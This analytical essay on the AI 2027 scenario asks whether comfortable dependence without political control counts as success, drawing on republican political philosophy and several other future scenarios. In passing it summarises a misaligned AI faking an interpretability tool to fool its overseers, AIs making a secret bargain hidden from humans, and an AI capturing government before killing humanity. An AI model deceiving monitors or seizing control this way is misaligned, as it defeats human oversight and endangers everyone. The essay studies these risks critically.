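Kokotajlo and colleagues use almost the same three sentences to describe the economy of mid-2028 in the race ending and of October 2028 in the slowdown ending. The first two sentences are identical except for the name of the AI and one synonym. In both endings, workers don't mind losing their jobs, output and tax revenue soar, and politicians who take the AI's advice become generous towards people with no livelihood. The third sentence, about medicine, contains the only difference a patient would notice. New drugs appear every week in both endings, but approval is still "excruciatingly slow" in the race ending, while the US drug regulator has superintelligent staff in the slowdown ending.

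The likeness continues through 2029:

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Income | An "incredibly luxurious" universal basic income | A "generous" basic income |
| Work | A charade of people's old jobs, and a few niche trades such as collecting scrap equipment | Makeshift government jobs |
| Health and poverty | Cures for most diseases, no poverty | Cures for many diseases, no poverty |
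| Great fortunes | Early investors become trillionaires | Billionaires become trillionaires |
| Free time | Most people choose "hyper-entertainment" | Many people settle into consumerism, others into religion or a simpler life |
| Discontent | Critics post angry messages that change nothing | The AI's skill at public relations smooths over much of it |
| Peace | A US–China treaty, enforced by a new AI | The same, agreed in July 2028 |

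If anything, the race ending is the more comfortable of the two. The endings are most alike in their treaties. In both, the new AI is called Consensus-1, and the public version of the deal hides a private bargain between the American and Chinese AIs, so nobody following the news could tell the two treaties apart. In the race ending both of those AIs are misaligned, and Consensus-1 inherits the goals of both. In the slowdown ending the American AI is loyal and tells the White House about the bargain.

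Other differences would be visible. In the slowdown ending, people argue in public about where society is heading, and Chinese protesters get free elections. In the race ending, the AI has captured government and the media, and in 2030 its factories begin to spread into areas where people live. But a misaligned superintelligence that wanted people's trust could also stage a public debate. In the race ending, to reassure the Oversight Committee, Agent-5 builds a tool for reading its own thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test case, then falsely shows that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless.

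A woman of 85 who dies of old age in December 2029 could have the same last two years, day for day, in both endings. If the slowdown ending was better for her, the reason must be something she never noticed. For almost everyone else it is obviously better, because in the other ending the AI kills them in mid-2030. So the endings differ in who controls the AI and in what happens next.

Suppose there were a third version in which Consensus-1 kept people in luxury forever. Readers who would call that a good ending care only about what happens to people. Readers who would still object must also care who is in charge, and they have to explain why rule by a committee of 10 to 20 people is so much better.

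Kokotajlo and colleagues make a similar comparison in a footnote. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis warned that the power to remake human nature would belong to a few "Conditioners", who could "cut out all posterity in what shape they please". In the footnote, the Conditioners are Agent-4 and its Chinese counterparts in the race ending and, even in the happier slowdown ending, the Oversight Committee. By this comparison, a contented public is weak evidence that all is well, because Conditioners can decide what will make later generations content.

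### What the writers approve of

Parts of the slowdown ending read like a celebration. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it to show "a more hopeful way things could end", and its last lines describe the dawn of a new age that is "unimaginably amazing in almost every way". They also expect most people's long-run outcome to be very positive compared with what those people expected in 2025. In a world with cures for many diseases and no poverty, people could easily exceed those expectations without having any say in government.

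An appendix to that forecast describes a future in which the committee keeps its power indefinitely, which Kokotajlo and colleagues call plausible. Either they think this future is less likely than the alternative, or they think most people would do very well even under the committee's permanent rule. The second view is a judgement about welfare, and someone can hold it while regarding the committee as illegitimate.

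Other parts suggest unease, such as the phrase "opium haze". Kokotajlo and colleagues write that "some would call" the surveillance system dystopian, without saying whether they would, and then add that it is competently run. The government "mostly" leaves people to find their own way, and a footnote lists the exceptions. Someone must decide who owns the resources in space, what rights digital minds have, whether people may make unlimited copies of their own brains, whether parents may use AI to ensure that their children never lose their faith, and which secrets the government may keep for ever. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't say who decides, but the committee's members can as long as the committee controls the AIs.

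The disclaimers from Kokotajlo and colleagues don't settle whether the slowdown ending is presented as a success, because they mostly concern how it comes about. Someone can reject many of the choices in it, as they do, and still like the outcome. The ending succeeds by their standard that humans remain in control, although only a very small group of people has that control.

They also write that many people, most notably Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like this ending, and ask them to sketch in ten pages what success would look like. A footnote adds that most people they have spoken to at the leading companies don't expect to need a slowdown. So the slowdown ending is partly a challenge to the industry, showing where its plan might lead if its luck continues. Elsewhere they say they hope that "what we depict does not come to pass".

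The clearest evidence is an ending that the *AI 2027* team abandoned. After the scenario came out, a reader asked for a good ending that needed no warning, and one of the writers replied that the team had tried to write one. In that version, the leading American and Chinese projects both stop when they find clear evidence of misalignment. The two countries sign a treaty to pause, negotiated by humans rather than AIs, and take one to 20 years, or longer, to solve alignment. No single party gets exclusive access to an AI that will do anything its user asks, and many different groups have seats in the body that governs the project. At the end, a large fraction of humanity helps decide what the superintelligence should value, with some voting power. One option was to give each person a share of the resources in space and let people bargain, under rules against blackmail and using the resources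 to cause immense harm. The writer said that the team couldn't make this ending feel realistic.

The summary does not mention incomes, cures or flying cars. The team turned the slowdown ending into one they could endorse by changing who makes the decisions and how much time those people have. Plan A, published 15 months after *AI 2027*, has much the same outline. Plan A avoids the problem of realism by assuming that Americans choose well.

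Since then, the writers and their interviewers have described the slowdown ending more harshly than the original text did. In a 2025 interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo called it a "terrifying path", again meaning the route, a last-minute pause by one side. Introducing the 2026 interview, Rodriguez and Cox describe the outcomes of *AI 2027* as extinction or "an irreversible concentration of power". Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, says in his Astral Codex Ten post that it portrays "oligarchy or extinction". He was introducing a rival plan, which gave him a reason to make the old ending look worse, and the appendix on who rules allows that the committee might give way. But the harsher label doesn't contradict the original, which included the footnote on Conditioners from the start.

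Kokotajlo says in the 2026 interview that he cares so much about control because superintelligence would be extremely effective in a domestic power struggle. He argues that a president can't use nuclear weapons to become dictator, because threatening one's own cities is a poor way to win such a struggle. With superintelligence, he sees "a very real chance" that the US would stop being a democracy.

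The AI Futures Project recommends even Plan A only as the least bad option, and Alexander describes it as a floor that politicians' proposals ought to beat. It also ends with humans somewhat dependent on the AIs. Alexander writes that after the handover of 2040 the aligned AIs "continue to let humans run the policy layer". He means this as reassurance, but "let" implies that the AIs could stop them.

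### Readers who saw an endorsement

*LessDoom*, a blog post published the day after *AI 2027*, agrees with much of the forecast but predicts that most people will ignore its disclaimers. It argues that a document with two roads, one leading to "abundance and democracy everywhere" and the other to everybody's death, works as a policy endorsement whatever its writers say. This is one blogger's guess about other readers, but the blogger is also an example, having read the scenario closely enough to criticise its technical assumptions and still come away with "democracy everywhere". That phrase fits the elections in China but leaves out the committee in Washington.

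The post's other complaint is that *AI 2027* has no ending in which the US slows down and a Chinese laboratory wins, although fear of that outcome is the main reason not to slow down. A commenter replied that a misaligned AI kills everyone whichever country builds it, so which country wins matters only if the AI is aligned. In that case, the commenter thought China and the US were about equally likely to do more harm with it.

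The missing ending would test whether American readers count comfort without control as success. Suppose a committee in Beijing controlled an aligned superintelligence, paid every American a generous basic income, cured their diseases and mostly limited its surveillance to real crime. Many Americans who feel relief at the slowdown ending would presumably call this a defeat, though their daily lives would be the same in both. Most people outside the US are already in that position in the slowdown ending, with control held in Washington instead of Beijing.

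### The kindly master

The case against comfortable dependence has four steps:

1. Somebody can change or cut off what people live on, whenever they like.
2. The people who live on it can't stop them or call them to account.
3. People in that position are unfree, even if nobody ever harms them.
4. A society whose people are unfree has failed, however comfortable they are.

The claim that people can be unfree without suffering any harm comes from republicanism, a tradition that has little to do with the US party. The philosopher Philip Pettit helped to revive it and sets it out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003). Roman writers contrasted a free citizen with someone who lived in the power of a master, or *dominus*. On this view freedom is non-domination, meaning that nobody has arbitrary power over a person. The more familiar view is that people are free as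 long as nobody actually interferes with them.

Pettit's example is the eighteenth-century American colonists. A writer of the time pointed out that even if London taxed them only a penny, a government that could take that penny could also take their last one. Britain may have been well disposed towards them, but "the subjects of a kindly master were subjects still". According to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, this reading of the tradition is still contested, though the idea doesn't depend on the history.

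In the race ending, 2029 is almost a textbook case of domination without interference. Everyone knows that the AIs could overpower them, and people trust the AIs more with each week that passes without treachery. These people lose their freedom in mid-2030 if freedom is non-interference, but they lost it a year or two earlier, while they were still enjoying life, if it is non-domination.

Whether anyone has such power in the benign endings depends on the details. If the Oversight Committee keeps control, everyone outside it is in the colonists' position. Pettit lists institutions that stop a state from becoming a master, including elections, limited terms of office, laws that bind the people who make them, separate branches of government and decisions that others can challenge. The committee has one such safeguard, which is that its members check each other. The Spec looks a little like a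 constitution, but the committee can rewrite it even though the Spec ought to restrain the committee.

In Plan A, American voters can remove the politicians who set the dividend, but the 4 billion adults abroad who receive money from Washington can't. Trammell and Ho argue that a public investment fund or a universal share of capital gives people more control than a basic income does. Shares can carry votes, for instance, and a scheme could let minority shareholders veto some changes in company policy. A democratically run fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more say over companies than millions of separate small holdings would. That would make post-work life less of the "golden cage" that New Work New Culture describes in the German title of its critique.

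It's less clear whether an AI with good values can be a master at all. Some philosophers think so, and compare people under a friendly superintelligence to the pets of kind owners. Critics reply that, by this argument, a loving and all-powerful God would enslave everyone merely by existing. Pettit says that a state which other people can force to serve the common interest doesn't dominate its citizens, and limits their choices only as a natural obstacle would. By that standard, whether the AI is a master depends on what keeps its behaviour good. If a committee can retrain it next week, the committee is the master. If nobody can change it and researchers have proved that it will keep to a known set of rules, it is closer to a natural obstacle than to a master. Even then, the people who chose the rules had power over everyone who comes later, which was Lewis's worry.

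A reader who doesn't care about non-domination can still object to dependence because it is risky. If there is a chance *q* each year that the rulers will turn on the people they keep, the chance of being safe for *n* years is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If *q* is 1%, someone with 40 years left to live has a one-in-three chance of seeing it happen, and someone with 400 years left, which the cures might allow, has a 98% chance. The yearly risk might fall over time, since rulers who are secure in power have less reason to fear anyone. But nobody in 2029 could measure it, and in the race ending the public's estimate of the risk fell each week as the killing came closer.

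### Children, volunteers and today's voters

Children live well without control, and nobody thinks a happy childhood is a failure. But parents' power is limited, because courts can take a child away from them, and part of their job is to prepare the child to live without them. Telling a competent adult what to do in the same way is usually insulting. Pensioners are a better example, since many live for decades after they stop earning. Their lives show that people can flourish without wages, which supports paying a dividend. But pensioners can vote, so their lives are little evidence about living without political control.

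Care home residents are a closer comparison. In 1976 the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin reported an experiment with 91 residents on two floors of a nursing home. They encouraged one group to make its own decisions and gave each resident a plant to look after. They told the other group that the staff were responsible for them, and nurses watered their plants. Three weeks later the first group was more active and said they were happier. The study is small and old, and it concerns control over daily life, which people in the slowdown ending keep. They can choose their hobbies, homes and friends but not who controls the AI, and the study doesn't show how much that would matter to them.

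Another reply is that people might choose comfortable dependence. Adults join armies and monasteries, where others direct most of their lives, and patients hand their bodies to surgeons. These choices don't make anyone a slave, because the person knows roughly what they are agreeing to and can usually leave eventually. The nearest thing to such a choice in the slowdown ending is the 2028 election, which the committee's defender wins. But voters don't know about the private bargain between the AIs or the secret orders to the AI they talk to, and if the committee then locks in its power, they can't change their minds. Mill thought that freedom couldn't include the freedom to give up freedom altogether. Even a fully informed vote would also bind people who weren't yet born, which is harder to defend than a choice for oneself.

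The strongest reply is that ordinary people already have little control. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter in 2008 had about a one-in-60-million chance of deciding the presidential election. According to the V-Dem Institute in Sweden, 72% of the world's people lived under autocracies in 2024. Comfortable dependence would greatly improve their lives without reducing their control, so it would look like a loss mainly to people in democracies.

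Voters hold political control jointly, even if no one has it alone. Americans voted out sitting presidents in 1980, 1992 and 2020. Autocracies also end. Francisco Franco ruled Spain for 36 years until his death in 1975, and by the end of 1978 Spaniards had held free elections and approved a democratic constitution. A committee with loyal machines, and perhaps with cures for old age, might never give its subjects a chance to replace it. Comfortable dependence wouldn't be new for most of humanity, but it could last much longer.

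### Pleasure, desires and lists

Whether comfort without control counts as success also depends on what makes a life go well. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit sorted the answers into three families. Hedonists think only the quality of a person's experience counts. Desire theorists think a life goes well when the person gets what they want, even if they never find out. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as friendship, knowledge, achievement and perhaps self-rule, are good for people whether or not they want them.

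| | Pleasure | Satisfied desire | A list that includes self-rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race ending, before mid-2030 | Excellent | Poor for anyone who wants the AI to be on their side | Comfortable, but without self-rule or true beliefs about who is in charge |
| A misaligned AI that stays kind for ever | Excellent | Depends on whether people mind who rules them | Comfortable, without self-rule |
| Slowdown ending, if the committee keeps power | Excellent | Depends on whether people would still approve if they knew everything | Comfortable, without self-rule |
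| Slowdown ending, if power returns to the public | Excellent | Good | Good |

A hedonist can't object to comfortable dependence itself, only to the danger that it will end badly. A hedonist would also have trouble condemning the aftermath of the race ending, in which Agent-4's utopia includes engineered creatures, related to humans roughly as corgis are to wolves, that sit in imitation offices all day and excitedly approve of everything. If the creatures enjoy this and there are enough of them, a strict hedonist might prefer their world to the slowdown ending. Many people will take that as an argument against hedonism.

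The theory that well-being depends on satisfied desires can explain why the woman who died in December 2029 was worse off in the race ending. She presumably wanted the AI to care about her family, but it was planning to kill them. On this theory, her unfulfilled wish was bad for her even though she never knew, just as a spouse's secret affair can be bad for a husband who dies happy.

One weakness of the theory is that it implies rulers can improve people's lives by changing what they want. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach aren't worth having. A public that stops wanting a say in government has one fewer unsatisfied desire. Some desire theorists therefore count only the desires people would have if they were fully informed. On that version, the secret instructions to the public AI in May 2028 are central, because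 they make the public's approval worthless as evidence of what informed people would want.

Most people today want a say in how they are governed. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 24 countries in 2023, a median of 77% called representative democracy a good way to govern. A median of 74% also thought elected officials don't care what people like them think, so many already believe they lack the say they want.

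Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer (2000) tested whether having a political say makes people happier by comparing over 6,000 residents of Swiss cantons, which differ widely in how much citizens can decide by referendum. People were happier where they had more of these rights, and foreigners, who couldn't vote, gained less, as one would expect if taking part matters in itself. But when David Dorn and colleagues (2008) used newer data, the relationship disappeared once they accounted for cultural differences between the cantons, such as language. Even if the original result holds, it compares degrees of democracy within a very democratic country, so it can't show what happens when people lose control completely.

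If a list of what makes a life good includes self-rule, a life of comfortable dependence is worse in itself for lacking it, but not necessarily a failure. Someone under a dictatorship today can have a loving family, good friends and absorbing interests, and most people would call that a good life with something important missing. It would be a failure only if self-rule outweighed everything else on the list, or if the other goods depended on it. Some of them partly do, since people can't know the truth about their country if the authorities have rigged their adviser.

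Pettit's argument doesn't depend on any of these theories. It concerns what a society owes its members, and a society can wrong people without making them worse off. A kindly master who feeds a slave better than the slave could feed himself still wrongs him. Someone who takes this view can accept that the slowdown ending is very positive for most people and still deny that it is a success.

### Provided for, without grandchildren

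In June 2025 three writers answered the *AI 2027* team's invitation for alternative timelines with a story about what they called a medium future. In it, AI transforms society but nobody can build superintelligence, because making AI much smarter than a clever person takes more computing power than anyone can supply. The ending isn't benign in the sense used for the others, but it makes comfort easier to consider on its own, because no AI rebels and nobody dies in a catastrophe.

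An AI company launches a social network in the winter of 2025–26 that generates most of its own content and tailors it to each user. Within two years the network also supplies artificial friends and partners. US unemployment reaches 15% in early 2029, and the president signs a law giving every adult $1,000 a month. By 2035 a third of Americans still have jobs on paper, but at most a fifth of them do real work. That is at most about 7% of Americans, close to the 8% who have jobs in Plan A.

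Medicine advances three times faster than in the mid-2020s, and most cancers look curable within a decade. A few owners hold about as much power as the ruling classes of history's worst eras, and they keep everyone else comfortable because it's cheap. Most people spend their days on the network. Two-thirds of parents leave child-rearing to a rented robot, and few people have children. The fertility rate falls towards 0.1 births per woman, far below the 2.1 or so needed to keep a population steady. At that rate each generation is about a twentieth the size of the one before, so 80 million Americans would have around 200,000 grandchildren.

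The story ends with the line "Instead, we go gently." One reader took this to mean extinction and thought it unlikely, because a small group that kept having children, perhaps for religious reasons, would grow exponentially. One of the writers replied that the line meant the end of human endeavour and a population collapse, not outright extinction, and put the chance of a massive crash at about 70% if the rest of the scenario came true. Another reader expected the population to grow, because people now have fewer children than they want partly for lack of time and money, and people in the story have both. That reader worried that a much larger population would rely on AI to distribute its food, and that a small fault could then starve millions.

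The scenario presents this future as sad, even though nearly everyone in it is comfortable and apparently gets what they want. Lost political control is part of the reason, but most of the regret is that people never reach the stars or master physics, and that they stop making real friends and raising families. The slowdown ending feels like a success because people settle the solar system, even though many of those who stay on Earth spend their days much as the network's users do.

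## Scenarios that describe daily life more fully, and why most do not

Readers know how the network's users spend their days because the three writers describe it. The slowdown ending has far less to go on. By a rough hand count, its main text runs to about 5,050 words without notes and appendices, and Kokotajlo and colleagues divide them roughly like this:

| Subject | Words | Share |
|---|---|---|
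| China, the treaty and the coup | 1,450 | 29% |
| The Oversight Committee, politics and elections | 1,325 | 26% |
| Alignment | 1,230 | 24% |
| Robots and factories | 380 | 8% |
| Wealth, tax revenue and the debate about the future in 2029 | 240 | 5% |
| The public's mood before 2029 | 230 | 5% |
| How people live in 2029 | 140 | 3% |
| Space | 55 | 1% |

Some sentences would fit two rows, so another reader's figures would differ a little. The 140 words, about half a minute's reading, cover the makeshift jobs, the basic income, consumerism, religion, the adviser on the phone, clean cities and the end of poverty abroad.

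No ordinary person in the ending has a name. The only living person named as receiving anything in 2029 is the billionaire Peter Thiel, who gets a flying car. Nobody goes to school, moves house or looks after an elderly parent. Children appear only in the footnote about parents who might use AI to keep them religious, which also mentions neighbours as people to convert. A few sentences in February 2028 describe resentment and unease in Europe, Russia, the Middle East, Africa and South America, and one later sentence mentions the end of poverty in developing countries.

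Plan A has more room to describe the good years. In his Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander recommends the scenario's entries for 2033 to 2037 to anyone who wants more "pleasant fantasies", but his own summary of life in those years mentions only the dividend, the cures, the flying cars and that "Various social ills get ended."

### Office workers, robot plumbers and cults

Shortly before *AI 2027* came out, a blogger published a much fuller account of daily life in a three-part scenario for 2025 to 2040. Developers learn to control their AIs' goals in time, and nearly all Americans are reasonably well off in 2040, but the ending isn't benign, because billions of people elsewhere still live badly and hardly anyone has a say in what happens.

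In this story, people keep their jobs after AI takes over most of the work. By the late 2020s, office staff in rich countries supervise AIs, mostly in name only. They attend a team meeting, check on the AIs and approve whatever the law or a contract requires a human to approve, which takes a few hours. Many feel quietly guilty and spend the rest of the day chatting or looking at their phones. Companies stop hiring, but they seldom sack people in large numbers because profits are already up, firms that do so risk online outrage, and managers can't easily tell which employees have knowledge the company depends on. So people looking for a first job suffer first, along with workers in countries such as India and the Philippines, whose call centres lose their foreign customers to AI.

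Robots reach the manual trades in the early 2030s, and the US responds with a licensing scheme instead of a dividend like Plan A's. A 2033 law bars robot makers from selling household services directly to the public, so other people sell them. The blogger's example is Joe Smith of Prescott, Arizona, who might take out a government loan, buy ten plumbing robots and hire them out in town. The robots do the plumbing and an AI does the planning and the accounts, so Smith has little to do, but he counts as a small-business owner and nobody can call him a welfare recipient.

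The scheme partly solves a problem with cash payments, which is that they can mark people as jobless, but it leaves a few families in each district with most of the income. Each licence covers a district of perhaps 30,000 to 150,000 people. One robot plumber is as good as another, so open competition would wipe out the profit, and owners put their effort into keeping rivals from getting licences. Many other people give up on earning anything and move to places where housing is extremely cheap. In the EU, almost everyone lives on a state payment by 2036. They receive it through a patronage network that nobody could understand without AI, and in return they take part in official rituals.

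Cleverness no longer brings status, so people get ahead through charm, good manners and connections, and marrying into a family with licences, property or shares becomes a common ambition. Some young people look for achievement in virtual-reality games. Some ambitious young men move to countries too poor to have police drones and become criminals. Hundreds of thousands of small cults form around AI-invented leaders, and a founder can equip one with its own apps, news and encyclopedia for under $1,000. The most appealing groups collect art and fiction they love, train AIs on it and argue endlessly about the results. The blogger expects few outsiders to notice their work, and thinks refined human art is heading for extinction.

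Politics still responds to voters for a while. Robots are the main issue in the 2032 US election, and the Democrats lose after offering displaced manual workers retraining and new "meaning-creating" roles in government, education and the law. Many voters don't want to be retrained for a ceremonial post. This challenges *AI 2027*, in which people take up makeshift government jobs without complaint. Later in the decade, leaders begin to feel that their position no longer depends on the public. India, Bangladesh and Brazil ban robots and neural networks and take in people from rich countries who can't cope with the change. North Korea's government lets a large part of its population starve.

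By 2040 the world's manufacturing output is more than 1,000 times what it was in 2025, though governments find it hard to spend over 1% of their resources on people. One per cent of that output is still more than ten times the 2025 total, so the blogger thinks everyone could be materially comfortable within a few more years, though most would be powerless. In the story, people become comfortable but dependent through a long series of decisions that seemed sensible to those who made them, without a coup or a rogue AI.

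This much detail gives readers specific claims to dispute. One commenter thought it too extreme that sacked employees would start AI-powered cults that carry out assassinations. Another thought AI progress in the story slowed mysteriously around 2030 and expected a far stranger world after that. The blogger replied that AI research is still very fast in the story, but that raw intelligence is no longer the bottleneck. The commenter expected that within a year or two a robot economy could multiply about as fast as grass, whereas in the story robot production takes most of a decade to get going.

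The disagreement affects daily life because a life like Joe Smith's takes time to develop. A lender must design his loan, officials must issue licences, and local families must learn how to corner those licences. In the slowdown ending, robots become commonplace within about a year, which is too soon for customs like these to form. If the commenter is right about speed, much of the blogger's social detail would never happen, and a brief description of 2029 would be more reasonable than it looks.

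### Slower futures

*The future of AI*, hosted by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, also has more detail because it depicts slower change. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues built its five scenarios, which differ in whether AI speeds up its own development or levels off, and in whether one developer dominates or many compete. Each scenario has two endings.

In the "Plateau" scenario, developers run out of good data, and people debate at dinner parties whether automating everything improves life or just speeds up consumption. In its hopeful ending, "A bright winter", a last, enormous training run disappoints in 2027, AI shares crash, and most people get time to adapt. Doctors use AI for diagnosis and learn to cross-check its recommendations. Small models run on phones, and communities adapt them to their own languages. By 2029 most people regard AI as one more tool. In the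 bleaker ending, hackers get hold of uncensored models and attack shops and local governments, and young people adjust while older people feel increasingly cut off.

This scenario includes older people, small firms and towns, which the slowdown ending leaves out. But "A bright winter" has no superintelligence, so people keep their wages and much of their old lives, and the writers can describe 2029 by adjusting 2025. AI has also gone well past the limits that "Plateau" assumes, so the scenario is now more useful as an example of how to write about ordinary life than as a forecast.

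### A contest that required ordinary days

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, offered up to $100,000 in prizes for hopeful visions of the future, because its organisers thought the media portray the future as overwhelmingly dystopian. Entries to its *Worldbuilding competition* had to be set in 2045, at least five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas. Entrants had to write two "day in the life" pieces of 750 to 1,000 words, each about one person. They also had to submit a timeline with at least two events and one statistic for each year from 2022, short answers to a set of questions, and an original piece of art, music or video.

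At 1,500 to 2,000 words, the two days together are 11 to 14 times as long as the passage on how people live in 2029. Entrants had room for this because the rules had already settled most of the subjects that take up the slowdown ending. The rules stipulated that the US, the EU and China had kept an uneasy balance of power, that there had been no major war or global catastrophe, and that the future was looking bright. The organisers also told entrants that worldbuilding isn't prediction, so a world had to be believable and consistent but didn't have to be the most likely one.

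Teams from 44 countries entered, 144 in all, and the judges chose 20 finalists. A joint team from two Cambridge research centres won second prize, according to *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), an announcement by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. *To Light* by Mako Yass won first prize, and the host of the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine a World* podcast praised its storytelling in an episode about it. In Yass's 2045, drones deliver free medicine that extends life, people can upload their minds to computers, and some have moved into space. Everyone holds a nearly equal share of all resources.

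That equality contrasts sharply with the endings of the AI Futures Project, where the rich get the penthouses or most of the galaxies. Yass could choose equality because the contest asked for a world that people would want, whereas Kokotajlo and colleagues were asking what would happen next, and their answer included trillionaires. The comparison does not show how to reach the equal world.

A pleasant day is also easier to describe than a pleasant decade. The villagers of Marienthal might have enjoyed their first week without work, but a story about that week would have missed what happened to them later. A day-in-the-life story is better for showing what institutions exist and whom people depend on than for showing whether people can bear to live that way for years.

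### Why the good endings say so little

Most scenarios describe little of daily life partly because it is hard to predict. Kokotajlo and colleagues based their account of 2025 and 2026 largely on extending trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, and they warn in an appendix that later developments are inherently much less predictable. Nobody has a trend line for how laid-off workers will spend their time.

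Kokotajlo's record gives this explanation some support, because the technical predictions in his 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, have held up better than the social one. Alexander and others admire the forecast for its accuracy about AI. Kokotajlo also expected the internet to split into separate territories of censorship and propaganda, including one for the Western left and one for the Western right, with most people mostly staying inside one. Social media has become more partisan since then, but Americans of both parties still use many of the same sites.

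Kokotajlo and colleagues make specific guesses about other uncertain things, though. In their scenario, the Vice President has a five-point lead and the committee votes 6–4. They suggest in an appendix that the robot economy might eventually resemble a new kind of algae that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. They admit that this is hard to predict, much as the inventors of the steam engine couldn't have guessed how fast a car factory would produce its own weight in cars. They were specific in order to give readers something to argue with, and that reason would justify a guess about schools too.

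A better explanation is that the story is about control. The two endings branch at the committee's vote, and each stops soon after the reader learns who won. The race ending is almost as brief about daily life, although Kokotajlo and colleagues could have made it more dramatic by describing at length the happy people the AI was about to kill. The contest supports this explanation, because more than a hundred teams described ordinary days when the organisers asked for them and took war, catastrophe and the balance of power out of the plot. Writers can therefore describe daily life after advanced AI, but those trying to show how humanity survives write mostly about survival.

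The intended readers only partly explain why most scenarios say little about daily life. Worry about readers in Washington explains why Plan A's main text leaves out the galaxies, but not why it would leave out schools, pensions and jobs, which politicians hear about from voters every week. The Centre for Future Generations also writes for policymakers, and it describes dinner parties.

Some writers expect AI to work out the rest. In Alexander's post, the superintelligences of the 2040s solve whatever philosophical problems can be solved and then, with human governments, "help chart the best possible future for humanity among the stars". Leaving the stars to a wiser adviser is reasonable, since nothing has to happen there for decades, but daily life can't wait that long. A child who is seven in 2029 needs somewhere to go on Monday morning, while adults are still debating whether to consult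 Safer-∞ at all. Developers also have to decide what an AI should care about before it is capable enough to advise them, so they can't leave that decision entirely to the AI.

### Leaving the future blank

Forecasters have a respectable reason to say little about daily life. George Orwell argued in a 1943 essay that writers nearly always fail when they describe permanent happiness. He thought readers believe in the Cratchits' Christmas dinner in Dickens because it comes once a year, whereas utopias seem dull or faintly sinister. "Whoever tries to imagine perfection simply reveals his own emptiness," he wrote. A forecaster's account of a typical day in 2029 would probably reflect mostly the tastes of AI researchers in California.

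Leaving people to decide for themselves is also valuable in itself. If the point of abundance is that people can live as they like, a detailed picture of the good life might look like an instruction. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't rank the ways of life that people choose in 2029. They also expect so much more change by 2035 that any customs they invented for the scenario might last only a few years.

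Karl Marx took a similar line in 1873, when he mocked a reviewer who had complained that he didn't write recipes "for the cook-shops of the future". When the Bolsheviks took power in 1917, they had no worked-out account of how a socialist economy would set prices or feed its cities. They improvised, sent armed detachments to take grain from peasants, and in 1921 had to let private trade return. Marx's silence was only one cause, since Russia was also in a civil war. But people who know only what they want to get rid of may have to invent everything else in an emergency. The slowdown ending allows about a year between the first superintelligence and the end of most jobs.

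Alexander sees the same danger. He complains that people "can't even visualize what AI going well could look like", and he thinks governments need to know what they are aiming for before they regulate. The AI Futures Project has done more about this than almost anyone, and it is fair to challenge the AI companies, as it does, to describe success in ten pages. The challenge also applies to the project's own endings, because voters can't judge whether the slowdown ending is worth aiming for without knowing what happens to children in it.

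Detail also helps people find out that they disagree. In Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888), a man falls asleep in Boston in 1887 and wakes in 2000. Everyone receives an equal yearly income on a card, works from age 21 to 45 in a national industrial army, and listens to concerts at home by telephone. The book sold hundreds of thousands of copies, and readers founded more than 150 clubs to promote its ideas. William Morris, the designer and socialist, disliked its regimentation so much that he answered with *News from Nowhere* (1890), in which people make things by hand because they enjoy it. Both futures were socialist and prosperous, so a reader told only that poverty would end couldn't have chosen between them. Neither book was a good forecast, but both were useful to people deciding what they wanted.

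Forecasters therefore seem right to hold back on how people will choose to spend their time, but less so on the institutions people will depend on, because somebody will have to make decisions about those whether or not a forecaster describes them. Describing two days at the contest's minimum length would make the slowdown ending about 30% longer. If one description followed a ten-year-old girl in Ohio through a weekday in October 2029, Kokotajlo and colleagues would have to decide whether her school is open, whether a person teaches her, and what the lessons are for when few adults work. They would also have to decide whether her mother tells friends about her own makeshift job, and how the adviser answers when a child asks it who is in charge. They might get most of these details wrong, but readers could then correct them.
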